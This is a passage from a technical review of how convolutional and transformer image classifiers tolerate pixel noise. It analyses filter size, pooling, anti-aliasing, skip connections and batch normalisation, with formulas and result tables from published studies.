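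The ResNets' gentle decline is less impressive because they classified only about 70% of clean leaf images correctly, compared with 99.4% for VGG-16. The ranking again depends on the measure. Under impulse noise, with ResNet-101 as the reference at 100, VGG-16 has a lower corruption error than ResNet-50 (82 versus 102) but a higher score when only added errors are counted (166 versus 114).

The 70% may not be the best a ResNet can do on this task. de Andrade and colleagues were reproducing an earlier study in which both ResNets scored poorly, and they adjusted each network's final layers until its scores resembled the earlier ones. They ran no statistical tests and wrote that they were not trying to name a single best architecture. The images used for the robustness scores probably include some from the training set, since VGG-16's clean error was only 0.6% on those images but 5% on the held-out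 leaves.

### Which network wins where

In these studies, a VGG is more accurate than a ResNet of 50 or more layers only when the task has ten classes or fewer and the networks were trained or adapted on a fairly small dataset. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images, ResNet-50 is more accurate. The number of classes and the amount of training data change together, so the studies can't show which of them matters. A useful test would be to train VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet, then limit their predictions to ten of its classes. If VGG-19 were then more accurate under noise, the number of classes would be the more likely cause.

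The table lists the most accurate network first, except where it says otherwise.

| Study | Images and classes | Damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, 2016 | ImageNet, 1,000 | Gaussian noise | VGG-16 ahead of GoogLeNet, VGG-CNN-S and a copy of AlexNet |
| Roy and colleagues, 2018 | Printed digits, 10; photographs, 8 | Gaussian noise | VGG-16 and VGG-19 ahead of ResNet-50, Inception v3 and MobileNet |
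| Roy and colleagues, 2018 | Same | Salt-and-pepper noise, 20% to 80% of pixels | Capsule network ahead of all others; MobileNet badly hurt |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019 | ImageNet, 1,000 | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | ResNet-50, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, ResNet-18, VGG-19 |
| *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, 2019 | ImageNet, 1,000 | All 15 ImageNet-C corruptions | EfficientNet-B1, EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 |
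| Cheng and Hu, 2020 | Handwritten digits, 10 | Four pixel rules, 200 steps | VGG-19 first under all four, by 0.02 to 22 points |
| Dai and Berleant, 2021 | CIFAR-10, 10 | Noise and rotation, alone and in pairs | VGG-19, ResNet-50, AlexNet; ResNet-50 loses least |
| Tang and colleagues, 2021 | ImageNet, 1,000 | All 15 ImageNet-C corruptions | ResNeXt-101 and large ResNets ahead of EfficientNet-B0 to B4 |
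| Swingler, 2022 | ImageNet training images, 1,000 | Random recolouring | Inception v3, EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50, by noise tolerated |
| Hoover and colleagues, 2025 | X-rays, 2 | Gaussian noise, level 0.001 | VGG-16 far ahead of ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2-S |
| de Andrade and colleagues, 2025 | Mango leaves, 8 | Four kinds of noise, averaged over severity | LCNN, VGG-16, the two ResNets, Xception |

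## How the first layers and pooling pass on pixel noise

The comparisons so far rank whole networks, and the ranking changes with the images and the noise. Single parts of a network are easier to study, because one can calculate how much noise comes out of a filter or a pooling layer. That amount depends mainly on whether the pixel changes cancel. Averaging many pixels removes most of the noise if some pixels become brighter and others darker, but it can't remove a change that brightens or darkens them all.

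### One weighted sum

Whether the first layer is fully connected or convolutional, each of its outputs starts as a weighted sum of pixel values, z. If pixel i has weight wᵢ and changes by dᵢ, the sum shifts by

Δz = Σ wᵢdᵢ

with i running over the changed pixels. The other pixels have no effect on the shift.

Suppose n pixels change, and treat the products wᵢdᵢ as independent random numbers with mean m and standard deviation s. Means add up, and so do the variances of independent numbers, so

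mean of Δz = n · m, standard deviation of Δz = √n · s

If each change is equally likely to brighten or darken its pixel, m is zero and only the spread grows. If every change brightens its pixel by d, m is d times the average weight. Unless that average is zero, the mean shift grows in proportion to n and exceeds the spread once n passes (s/m)².

For example, let black be 0 and white be 1, so each change has size 1. Suppose the weights average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the network's answer changes if the sum rises by more than 2. The probabilities below assume that the shift follows a bell curve.

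| Pixels changed | Random signs: spread | Random signs: chance of a rise above 2 | All brightened: mean shift | All brightened: spread | All brightened: chance of a rise above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | under 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.32 | under 0.1% |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.63 | 3% |
| 100 | 1.02 | 2.5% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 200 | 1.44 | 8% | 4.0 | 1.41 | 92% |

Up to about 25 pixels, the direction of the changes hardly matters. By 200 pixels it decides the outcome.

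Most of the noise in Cheng and Hu's digit experiment adds up in a unit's weighted sum rather than canceling. Black to white only brightens pixels, and white to black mostly darkens them. Random inversion also mostly brightens, because about four-fifths of a digit's pixels are black. The effect on the sum depends on the sign of wᵢdᵢ, the weight times the change in the pixel, and random inversion can give that product the same sign almost everywhere. For example, a unit might have positive weights where the stroke of a 3 usually runs and negative weights elsewhere. On an image of a 3, inverting a stroke pixel removes a positive contribution and inverting a background pixel adds a negative one, so both lower the sum.

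Edge alteration comes closest to balance, since it picks pixels on both sides of the outline, where neighbouring weights are likely to be similar. The fully connected network had 60.9% accuracy after 200 steps of edge alteration, compared with 31% to 41% under the other three rules. This result fits the calculation, although some edge changes also undo earlier ones, which would help any network.

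### Larger filters in the stem

Gaussian noise has a mean of zero, so only the spread matters. If each pixel receives independent noise with variance σ², a filter's output has noise variance σ² · Σw², where the sum runs over the filter's squared weights. A filter that averages a k×k square has k² weights of 1/k² each, so it passes on a share

k² · (1/k²)² = 1/k²

of the noise energy, as engineers call the variance. Doubling the side of the filter leaves a quarter as much.

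Kim and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for a wider class of low-pass filters, which keep gradual changes in brightness and suppress rapid ones. They assume that a filter of side k responds to a pattern of spatial frequency r with a strength of at most

(1 + βkr)^(−1−δ)

where β and δ are positive constants. A standard identity turns the sum of squared weights into an average of squared responses over all frequencies. The assumption confines the large responses to a disc of frequencies whose radius shrinks as 1/k. The area of the disc, and with it the noise energy, therefore shrinks as 1/k². In simulations with averaging filters, the share passed on was 0.0625 at k = 4 and 0.00097 at k = 32, almost exactly 1/k².

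The assumption is the weak point, because Kim and colleagues checked it on averaging filters and Gaussian blurs, which are low-pass by design, whereas a trained stem also contains filters that pick out edges and fine texture. For example, a 7×7 filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has weights of +1 and −1 and zeros elsewhere, so it passes on twice the noise variance of a single pixel despite its size.

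For evidence from real networks, they ranked 1,174 pretrained models from timm, a public library of image classifiers, by ImageNet accuracy before and after adding Gaussian noise to the test images. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation between 20% and 44% of the full brightness range. They counted a model as robust if it rose in the ranking once noise was added. Many of the models were vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and use filters of the same size to turn each patch into a list of numbers, so a transformer's patch size is its stem filter size.

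Here are seven of the transformers, all "base" size. Accuracies are in per cent, and "larger set" means training began on more photographs than standard ImageNet contains.

| Training | Patch side | Image side | Clean | With noise | Points lost | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 | 224 | 79.15 | 62.21 | 16.9 | 862 → 487 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 224 | 74.90 | 58.44 | 16.5 | 1,075 → 569 |
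| ImageNet | 16 | 384 | 81.10 | 60.23 | 20.9 | 676 → 524 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 384 | 78.75 | 59.65 | 19.1 | 893 → 539 |
| Larger set | 8 | 224 | 85.80 | 73.50 | 12.3 | 145 → 118 |
| Larger set | 16 | 224 | 84.53 | 71.19 | 13.3 | 257 → 192 |
| Larger set | 32 | 224 | 80.71 | 65.31 | 15.4 | 719 → 392 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that large patches make a model more robust, but their evidence looks much stronger when measured by rank than by accuracy. The model with 32-pixel patches in the second row climbed 506 places, the largest rise they report. But it started near the bottom, so it had plenty of room to rise, and it lost almost as many points of accuracy as the 16-pixel model above it. In the last three rows, the models with larger patches lost more accuracy and still climbed further. Their main table has seven pairs of models that differ only in using 16-pixel or 32-pixel patches. The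 16-pixel model was more accurate under noise in all seven, and the 32-pixel model lost fewer points in only four.

The evidence that smaller images help is stronger. In all twelve pairs that differ only in image size, the model with the smaller input lost fewer points of accuracy under noise. In nine of them, it was also more accurate under noise, despite being less accurate on clean images.

The other part of the evidence comes from ResNet-50s trained from scratch on five collections of photographs, showing pets, aircraft, birds, cars and assorted objects, with about 7,000 to 16,000 images each. The networks varied in stem filter size and input resolution, with five random seeds per setting. They were trained on clean images and tested with noise about half as strong as before. Larger filters and smaller images both raised accuracy under noise. This is better evidence for large filters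 than the ranking, because the networks shared a training procedure.

The size of the first filter can't explain how the architecture families rank under noise. An averaging filter the size of ResNet-50's 7×7 first layer passes on 2% of the noise energy, while a 3×3 one, the size used in VGG-19 and EfficientNet, passes on 11%. ResNet-50 beats VGG-19 under noise on ImageNet, but EfficientNet tolerated more random recolouring of photographs than ResNet-50 did, and VGG-19 did best on the digits. Later layers can also make up for a small first filter. Two 3×3 averages in a row, which VGG-19 could form before its first pooling step, pass on only 5.5%.

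### Shrinking the grid

Every network here shrinks its grids several times. If the noise is independent, keeping every second pixel leaves each remaining pixel as noisy as before, but averaging neighboring pixels first reduces the noise. Kim and colleagues prove that if a suitable low-pass filter is applied before shrinking by a factor s, the noise energy per remaining pixel falls as 1/s². With such a filter, shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels a side, a factor of about 1.71, leaves roughly 34% of the noise energy per pixel.

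The theorem applies to noise that is in the image before downsizing. If the noise is added afterwards, the pixels are equally noisy at both sizes, so any advantage of the smaller image must have another cause.

Shrinking without a filter also causes aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into coarse ones. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, keeping every second pixel gives a solid black or white row, depending on where the sampling starts. Fine-grained noise can likewise turn into coarse blotches that later layers cannot distinguish from real features.

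Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, pointed out that max pooling has this problem because it takes the maximum at every position, then keeps only every second result. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, pooling in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang's fix is to blur between the two steps, which changes the outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, so they differ far less. This also works for strided convolutions, with the blur placed after the rectifier.

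Adding a five-pixel blur in this way lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.4 to 73.4. Noise and pixelation were among the corruptions on which error fell most. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

*Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) examines where a network needs a blur filter. A 7×7 stem is large enough to learn its own blur during training, but a 1×1 filter can't blur because it covers a single position. ResNet-50 has 1×1 filters with stride 2 on the skip paths where the grid shrinks, so it discards three of every four positions there without smoothing.

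Their experiments on clean ImageNet photographs fit this account. A small fixed blur on the strided skip paths raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.5% to 77.2%. The same blur at the 7×7 stem lowered it to 76.1%, and blurring at every convolution lowered it to 73.9%. The best version, with blurs at the skip paths, the max pooling and the strided blocks, reached 77.5%.

The benefit under noise is harder to judge. On ImageNet-C, Vasconcelos and colleagues' anti-aliased network had a corruption error of 68 for Gaussian noise and 70 for impulse noise, against 80 and 83 for the published ResNet-50. But a ResNet-50 that they trained themselves without added blur had errors of 70 and 72. It had trained for twice as many epochs, so the match isn't perfect, but anti-aliasing probably accounts for only about 2 of the 12 or 13 points. When they also distorted the training images at random, the blurs made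 no real difference, with errors of 60 and 60 without them and 59 and 61 with them.

Anti-aliasing raised EfficientNet's clean accuracy only from 76.40% to 76.65%, compared with a gain of almost a full point for ResNet-50. The EfficientNet blocks that shrink its grids use filters of at least 3×3 and have no skip path, so each one can learn some smoothing. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the automated search behind EfficientNet may have found a design that partly avoids aliasing. If so, aliasing is unlikely to explain EfficientNet-B1's collapse on speckled digits.

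### Average and max pooling

Suppose a pooling window contains k values, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Kim and colleagues compare the pooled output with what the same window would give without noise. For average pooling, the error is the average of the k noise values, so

mean error = 0, variance = σ²/k

Max pooling overestimates the true maximum on average. The noisy maximum is at least as large as the noisy value at the position of the true maximum, and the noise at that position averages zero. The average error is largest when all the clean values are equal, because the pooled value is then the clean value plus the largest noise value.

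| Window | Average pooling: mean squared error | Max pooling: mean error | Max pooling: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.25σ² | 1.03σ | 1.55σ² |
| 3×3 | 0.11σ² | 1.49σ | 2.56σ² |
| 4×4 | 0.06σ² | 1.77σ | 3.41σ² |

A larger window makes average pooling more accurate and max pooling less accurate, though the error of max pooling grows only logarithmically with window size and never exceeds σ²(2 log(2k) + 2). If one clean value is far above the others, noise rarely changes which value is largest, so max pooling returns that value with its noise, and the mean squared error approaches σ².

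Average pooling also changes less than max pooling in the worst case. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε can move the average of k values by at most ε/√k, but it can move the maximum by the full ε if it falls entirely on the largest value.

To test this, Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling in ResNet-50's stem with either average pooling or nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps the value at one fixed position in each window. The table gives percentage accuracy on noisy test images, averaged over five training runs.

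| Images | Max | Nearest neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 |
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| Assorted objects | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 |

Average pooling was best on all five. Its lead over max pooling ranged from 16 points on aircraft to less than a point on birds, where the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. It was also best on all five with two other ResNets, of 50 and 101 layers. In those two networks, it lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.6 points. Using average pooling wherever the network shrinks its grids helped little more than changing the stem alone.

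Max pooling did better than nearest-neighbour pooling in eleven of the fifteen comparisons across the three ResNets, which fits the theory less well. Nearest-neighbour pooling always has a mean squared error of σ², so it should do better than max pooling in flat regions. Max pooling's upward error must do less harm than the calculation for equal values suggests, perhaps because one value in a window often stands out in real images. Max pooling also reliably keeps a strong feature that nearest-neighbour pooling may discard.

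Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010) show in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition* that max pooling can make two classes easier to tell apart when features are rare. They studied features that are either present (1) or absent (0) at each position. If a feature occurs at 10% of positions in pictures of one class and 1% in another, average pooling gives mean values of 0.10 and 0.01, a gap of 0.09. Max pooling over four positions gives means of 0.34 and 0.04, a gap of 0.30, though with a larger variance. Kim and colleagues' error measure does not capture this benefit.

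Kim and colleagues also compared four published variants of ResNet-50 and attribute the differences mainly to pooling. Types D and T, which use average pooling to shrink their grids, did better under noise than types C and S, which use strided convolutions. The fairest comparison is between C and D, which have identical stems, and D was ahead on all five datasets, by 1.3 to 12.7 points. On aircraft, D scored 30.4%, C 26.1% and S only 5.5%. But C and S shrink their grids in the same way and differ mainly in that S has twice as many channels in its stem. Pooling therefore can't explain the largest gap in the comparison, and none of the four theorems explains it either.

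The results for pets need particular caution because what appears to be the same type D network averaged 36.1% under noise in one set of five runs and 47.8% in another. That difference is larger than the gain from average pooling on the same images.

### Scaling the input

Before an image reaches the stem, most software subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another. A small divisor enlarges any noise in the image. If η is the change to the pixels, L is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change to its scaled input, and τ is the smallest of the three divisors, then

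change in output ≤ (L/τ) · ‖η‖

This is Kim and colleagues' fourth theorem, which they use to explain why CLIP models, trained to match pictures with captions, did poorly under noise. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, CLIP's smallest divisor is 0.261, while many vision transformers trained on labelled images use 0.5 for every channel. If L is the same, the bound for CLIP is therefore 0.5/0.261 ≈ 1.91 times as high. The constants usually paired with ImageNet have a smallest divisor of 0.224, which would make the bound 0.5/0.224 ≈ 2.23 times as high.

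Replacing the constants changed accuracy substantially in some tests. A CLIP model fine-tuned on pet photographs scored 76.3% under noise with its own constants, 87.2% with a divisor of 0.5 and 72.7% with the ImageNet constants. This is the order the theorem suggests. For a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the corresponding scores were 88.2%, 89.2% and 87.9%. The bound changes by the same factor for both models, but accuracy changed about ten times more for CLIP, so the divisor can't fully explain the effect.

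The divisor scales the picture along with the noise, so the ratio between them stays the same. A network trained from scratch could cancel the effect by making its first-layer weights larger or smaller. The constants matter most when someone changes them for a network that is already trained, as in these tests. They explain little about the relative robustness of VGG and ResNet when both use the same constants.

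### Specks and holes

Salt-and-pepper noise is closer to the digit experiment than Gaussian noise is, and Kim and colleagues extend their analysis to it in an appendix. Let each pixel in a patch of uniform brightness x turn black or white, with equal chances, with total probability q. The average over m pixels then has

mean error = q(½ − x)

and a variance that shrinks as 1/m. So average pooling is no longer unbiased. In a black patch with q = 0.2, the average rises by 0.1, and a larger window only makes the rise more predictable. Max pooling tends to amplify white specks. A pooling rule that takes the median recovers the original value exactly, provided that fewer than half of the window's pixels have changed.

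The appendix also covers Poisson noise, whose variance grows with brightness, as in a camera that counts photons. The 1/k² and 1/s² rates still hold approximately where brightness is nearly uniform. Kim and colleagues calculated these extensions but did not test them on trained networks. They list their focus on Gaussian noise as a limitation and warn that their results may not carry over to other kinds of images, such as medical scans or video.

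The formula of Boureau and colleagues shows how differently max pooling treats specks and holes. If white specks cover a share α of a black area, a window of P pixels contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − α)^P

When a tenth of the pixels in a black area turn white (α = 0.1), max pooling outputs white for 34% of 2×2 windows and 61% of 3×3 windows. When a tenth of the pixels in a white area turn black, a 2×2 window comes out black only if all four of its pixels are black, which happens in one of 10,000 windows. Max pooling therefore spreads white specks and fills black holes, while average pooling treats the two alike.

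Max pooling may explain part of the digit results, though this is my inference and neither Kim and colleagues nor Cheng and Hu tested it. If max pooling repairs gaps in the stroke and enlarges specks around it, VGG-19, which has five max-pooling layers, should do worse when black pixels turn white. After 200 steps it scored 62.14% under that rule and 74.83% when white pixels turned black. On its own this is weak support, because the black-to-white rule changes more pixels, and the difference almost disappears when both rules change the same number of pixels.

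Comparing VGG-19 with another network under the same rule avoids that problem, because both receive the same damage. ResNet-50V2 has only one max-pooling layer. After 200 steps, VGG-19 leads it by 26 points under white to black and by 6 points under black to white. VGG-19's extra pooling layers may be one reason it classifies broken strokes so well. If so, replacing them with average pooling and retraining the network should shrink its lead under white to black.

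Each step changes a whole 2×2 square of the enlarged digit. If a 2×2 pooling window lines up with one of these squares, it contains four copies of one value, so average and max pooling both return that value unchanged. VGG-19's first pooling layer avoids this only because two layers of filters have already mixed neighbouring squares.

Smoothing filters also remove less of this noise. For zero-mean noise, we can calculate the share that an averaging filter passes on by adding up the weights that fall on each square, squaring each total, and summing the results.

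| Averaging filter | Independent pixels | 2×2 squares |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 11% | 31% |
| 7×7 | 2% | 7% |

For very large filters, the share is four times as high as for independent pixels. Any given filter therefore helps less, and the ResNets' larger stem benefits them less on these digits than Kim and colleagues' formula for independent pixels would suggest.

EfficientNet-B1 has no max pooling, so max pooling cannot explain its much wider gap between the two rules, about 40 points after 200 steps. One possible cause is the step that rescales each channel according to its average over the whole grid. Most white specks push that average in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel, and specks in the background can change the network's response to the stroke. This too is an inference, and it doesn't explain why an equal number of dark gaps does less harm. Training EfficientNet-B1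 without the rescaling step, then repeating both rules at equal numbers of changed pixels, would show how much of the accuracy loss the step causes.

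## Skip connections, batch normalisation and depth

Differences between VGG and ResNet are most often attributed to batch normalisation, skip connections and depth, and the evidence is strongest for batch normalisation. In controlled tests on small images, networks trained without it were up to 21 points more accurate under Gaussian noise, but its effect on ImageNet is mixed. Extra depth helps ResNets but not every VGG. The few tests that remove skip connections suggest they help against noise, contrary to what Cheng and Hu concluded from images of digits.

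### How noise passes through residual blocks

Let δ be the change that noise makes to a block's input x. The block returns x + F(x), so its output changes by

δ′ = δ + F(x + δ) − F(x)

If δ is small, the difference between the two F terms is about Jδ, where J is the matrix of F's slopes at x. Over L blocks the disturbance becomes

δ_L ≈ (I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁) δ₀

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A plain network has the same product without the I's. The squared length of the disturbance after one block is

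‖δ + Jδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2 δ·Jδ + ‖Jδ‖²

So the disturbance shrinks only if F's response points against it, making the middle term negative enough to outweigh the last one. For example, suppose that F's response is a tenth as long as the disturbance in each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks.

| Direction of F's response | Size of the disturbance after 16 blocks |
|---|---|
| Same as the disturbance | 4.6 times the original |
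| At right angles to it | 1.08 times |
| Opposite to it | 0.19 times |

In the original ResNet block, the ReLU after the addition can't enlarge a disturbance, because setting negative values to zero never increases the difference between two numbers.

The size of the disturbance matters less than its size relative to the signal, which changes from block to block as well. Let F(x) be q times as long as x, let Jδ be r times as long as δ, and let both be at right angles to what entered the block. Each residual block then multiplies the ratio of noise to signal by

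√((1 + r²) / (1 + q²))

while a plain block multiplies it by r/q. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.4, 16 plain blocks raise the ratio 36-fold and 16 residual blocks raise it only 1.8-fold. With the two values swapped, the plain blocks cut the ratio to 3% of its original value and the residual blocks to 55%. In this simplified model, a skip connection limits how much a stack of layers can amplify noise, but also how much it can filter out. It passes on noise, as Cheng and Hu suspected, and it passes on the picture too.

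In some trained networks, F may matter little in many blocks. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports that many residual blocks still work on CIFAR-10 with random weights in place of their trained ones, possibly because the skip path dominates. Such blocks would neither amplify nor remove much noise. On ImageNet, a harder task, many of ResNet-18's blocks were sensitive to this change.

### Tests that change the skip path

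Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, changed the balance between the two paths by multiplying F by a constant h, so that each block computes x + hF(x). If the input changes by at most ε, and F's output changes by at most W in each of D blocks, the final change is at most

ε + hDW

A smaller h lowers this limit if W stays the same, but training could cancel the effect by making F larger. The limit also can never fall below ε, so it can't show that a network removes noise.

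Zhang and colleagues changed only h in their experiment. With 218-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, h = 0.1 gave higher accuracy than the usual h = 1 at every noise level, over five runs each. However, they put the noise in the training images and tested on clean ones, so the result concerns learning from noisy images rather than classifying them. The best h also depended on depth. It was near 0.1 for 110 and 218 layers, but anything from 0.1 to 2, including the usual 1, worked for 20 layers.

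Other experiments removed the skip connections altogether:

- Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, compared residual networks with plain counterparts. The residual networks were less sensitive to noise, both in a simplified form without batch normalisation and in their full form.
- *Deep Learning with Data Privacy via Residual Perturbation* (2024) injects noise inside an ensemble of small ResNets to protect the privacy of training data. At the same noise strength, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.5% with skip connections and 65.3% without.
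- *Sparsity Meets Robustness* (2020) removed them from a 20-layer ResNet trained to resist attacks. Accuracy fell on clean images and on adversarial perturbations.

All three of these controlled changes go against Cheng and Hu's claim, but none tests it closely. The second used noise inside the network, and the third used attacks. A gap of 2.2 points could also have arisen only because the network with skip connections was already better at the task. A closer test would use 18-layer networks, because He and colleagues found that an 18-layer network makes the same number of errors on clean ImageNet photographs with or without skip connections. Any gap under pixel noise would then be easier to attribute to the skip connections.

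Such tests are difficult partly because residual networks often rely on batch normalisation. *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants* (2018) concludes that without batch normalisation, or strong regularisation in its place, the values inside residual blocks grow without limit. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet without batch normalisation at h = 1, two of five runs failed.

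### Noise and the stored statistics

The means and variances that batch normalisation stores during training may not fit noisy test images. Zero-mean pixel noise adds variance to a filter's output without changing its mean. If the noise contributes as much variance as the clean images do, the normalised values have a variance of 2 instead of the 1 that later layers were trained on.

The rectifier turns this extra spread into a higher average because it clips only negative values. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average after clipping is 0.40 times the standard deviation, so here it rises from 0.40 to 0.56. The next layer therefore receives inputs with the wrong mean as well as the wrong variance. White specks on a black background can shift the mean as early as the first layer.

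Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured this mismatch in ResNet-50. For a single channel, their distance between the stored statistics and those of the corrupted images is the square root of

(σ_t/σ_s − 1)² + (μ_t − μ_s)²/σ_s²

where μ is a mean, σ a standard deviation, s marks the stored values and t the values on corrupted test images. Within a family of corruptions such as noise, ResNet-50's error rose almost in a straight line with the average distance. The largest mismatches were in the layers that shrink the grid, both early and late in the network.

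That is a correlation, and stronger noise would raise both quantities anyway. A better test is to keep the weights fixed and replace the stored statistics with new ones computed from the corrupted images, which requires no labels. When Schneider and colleagues did this, ResNet-50's average error on the three kinds of noise fell from 73.3% to 58.4%, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2.

They conclude that mismatched means and variances explain most of the accuracy lost to corruption, but the share appears to be only about 30% in their own figures. Noise adds 49 points to ResNet-50's clean error of 23.9%, and correcting the statistics removes 15 of those points. The rest remain even when every channel has the right mean and variance, because rescaling a channel doesn't separate the picture from the noise.

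The correction works with few images if it blends old and new values:

mean used = (N · stored mean + n · test mean) / (N + n)

with the same formula for the variance. Here n is the number of test images and N sets how much weight the stored value gets. With N = 16, a single corrupted image was enough to lower ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4. The images do need to share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, the error barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.9%.

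In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran the same test on several architectures, using 32 images each time. These are average accuracies on ImageNet-C, in per cent.

| Network | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32.9 | 41.8 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 35.4 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 48.7 |

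All three gained 9 or 10 points and their order stayed the same. Outdated statistics therefore reduce accuracy about as much in a batch-normalised VGG as in a ResNet, and they explain almost none of the gap between the two.

On CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues also corrected the batch normalisation statistics in one third of a network at a time. Correcting only the first third raised VGG-19's accuracy on corrupted images from 72.9% to 82.4%, slightly more than correcting the whole network (81.0%). Correcting only the middle or last third had no effect. ResNet-50 showed nearly the same pattern, so most of the damage that this correction can repair arises in the early layers.

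Replacing the stored batch normalisation statistics with estimates from 32 images can raise or lower accuracy. It raised a 20-layer ResNet's accuracy from 33.4% to 62.3% under moderate Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 90.4% to 82.6% under a brightness change that had barely affected the network before. Estimates from 32 images are rough, and their error outweighs the benefit of the replacement when the stored statistics were nearly right.

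### Networks trained without batch normalisation

With its statistics fixed, batch normalisation is a linear step, so a network without it could compute exactly the same function by building the constants into its weights. Schneider and colleagues make the related point that networks without batch normalisation also suffer from shifted values, and that these are harder to repair. If batch normalisation makes a network more fragile in some further way, it must do so by changing which weights training finds.

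In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained the same networks with and without batch normalisation. They chose VGG because it was originally designed without it. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with the ImageNet-C noise types, averaged over five severity levels. WideResNet-28 is a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels.

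| Network | Batch normalisation | Clean | Gaussian | Impulse | Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8 | No | 87.9 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 71.0 |
| VGG-8 | Yes | 88.7 | 56.4 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| VGG-13 | No | 91.7 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| VGG-13 | Yes | 93.0 | 43.6 | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| WideResNet-28 | One layer only | 94.6 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 71.7 |
| WideResNet-28 | Yes | 95.9 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 63.0 |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under noise in every pair. The VGG-8 pair is the fairest comparison because both versions had the same learning rate. The normalised VGG-13 started with a rate ten times higher, which may account for part of its 21-point deficit under Gaussian noise. The WideResNet without full normalisation used Fixup, a way of choosing starting weights that lets a residual network train stably.

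The table also compares a network with skip connections, the WideResNet, to one without them, VGG-13. With little or no batch normalisation, the WideResNet is about as accurate as VGG-13 under Gaussian and shot noise and more accurate under impulse noise. With full normalisation, it is more accurate under all three. This is only a correlation, because the networks also differ in depth and width. In a separate test with one fixed level of Gaussian noise, VGG-8 without normalisation scored 79% and the Fixup WideResNet scored 69%. Galloway and colleagues wrote that future work should isolate the role of skip connections.

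One of their experiments resembles Cheng and Hu's. They added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits at the original size, enlarged the images to 56 pixels a side, and classified them with a fully connected network of two hidden layers. Normalising one of those layers left clean accuracy at 98.2% but cut accuracy under noise from 93.8% to 79.3%.

Cheng and Hu's claim about residual designs rests on a comparison that can't separate the effect of skip connections from that of batch normalisation. Their three residual networks all use batch normalisation, whereas the original VGG-19 does not and their simple fully connected network probably did not. ResNet-50V2 has both features and still did well, which is hard to reconcile with either explanation.

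Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, suggest that normalisation makes a network learn more non-robust features, which help to predict the label but which a small change to the image can reverse. A VGG-16 without normalisation resisted noise better than normalised versions but did worse under fog and low contrast, which they think disturb mainly robust features.

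Benz and colleagues also tested group normalisation, which computes its means and variances from each test image instead of storing them. Under an attack on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 kept 34.0% accuracy without normalisation, 28.6% with batch normalisation and 26.7% with group normalisation. Stored statistics can't be the cause of the extra vulnerability, because group normalisation has it too. They also compared the gradient of the network's error, which measures how the error changes with each pixel, before and after adding slight noise to the image. Throughout training, the two gradients were less alike in networks with batch normalisation than in those without it.

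### The VGG-19 pair on ImageNet

On ImageNet photographs, the effect on VGG reverses. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that batch normalisation makes VGG-19 more robust to corruptions, including noise, but less robust to slight changes to the image. Lower scores are better in every row. Their top-5 distance measures reshuffling among the five most probable labels.

| Measure | VGG-19 | VGG-19 with batch normalisation |
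|---|---|---|
| mCE | 88.9 | 81.6 |
| Relative mCE | 122.9 | 111.1 |
| Mean flip rate | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Mean top-5 distance | 78.6 | 80.5 |
| Top-5 distance, Gaussian noise | 89 | 85 |
| Top-5 distance, shot noise | 88 | 82 |
| Top-5 distance, shifting the picture | 53 | 61 |
| Top-5 distance, tilting the picture | 74 | 80 |

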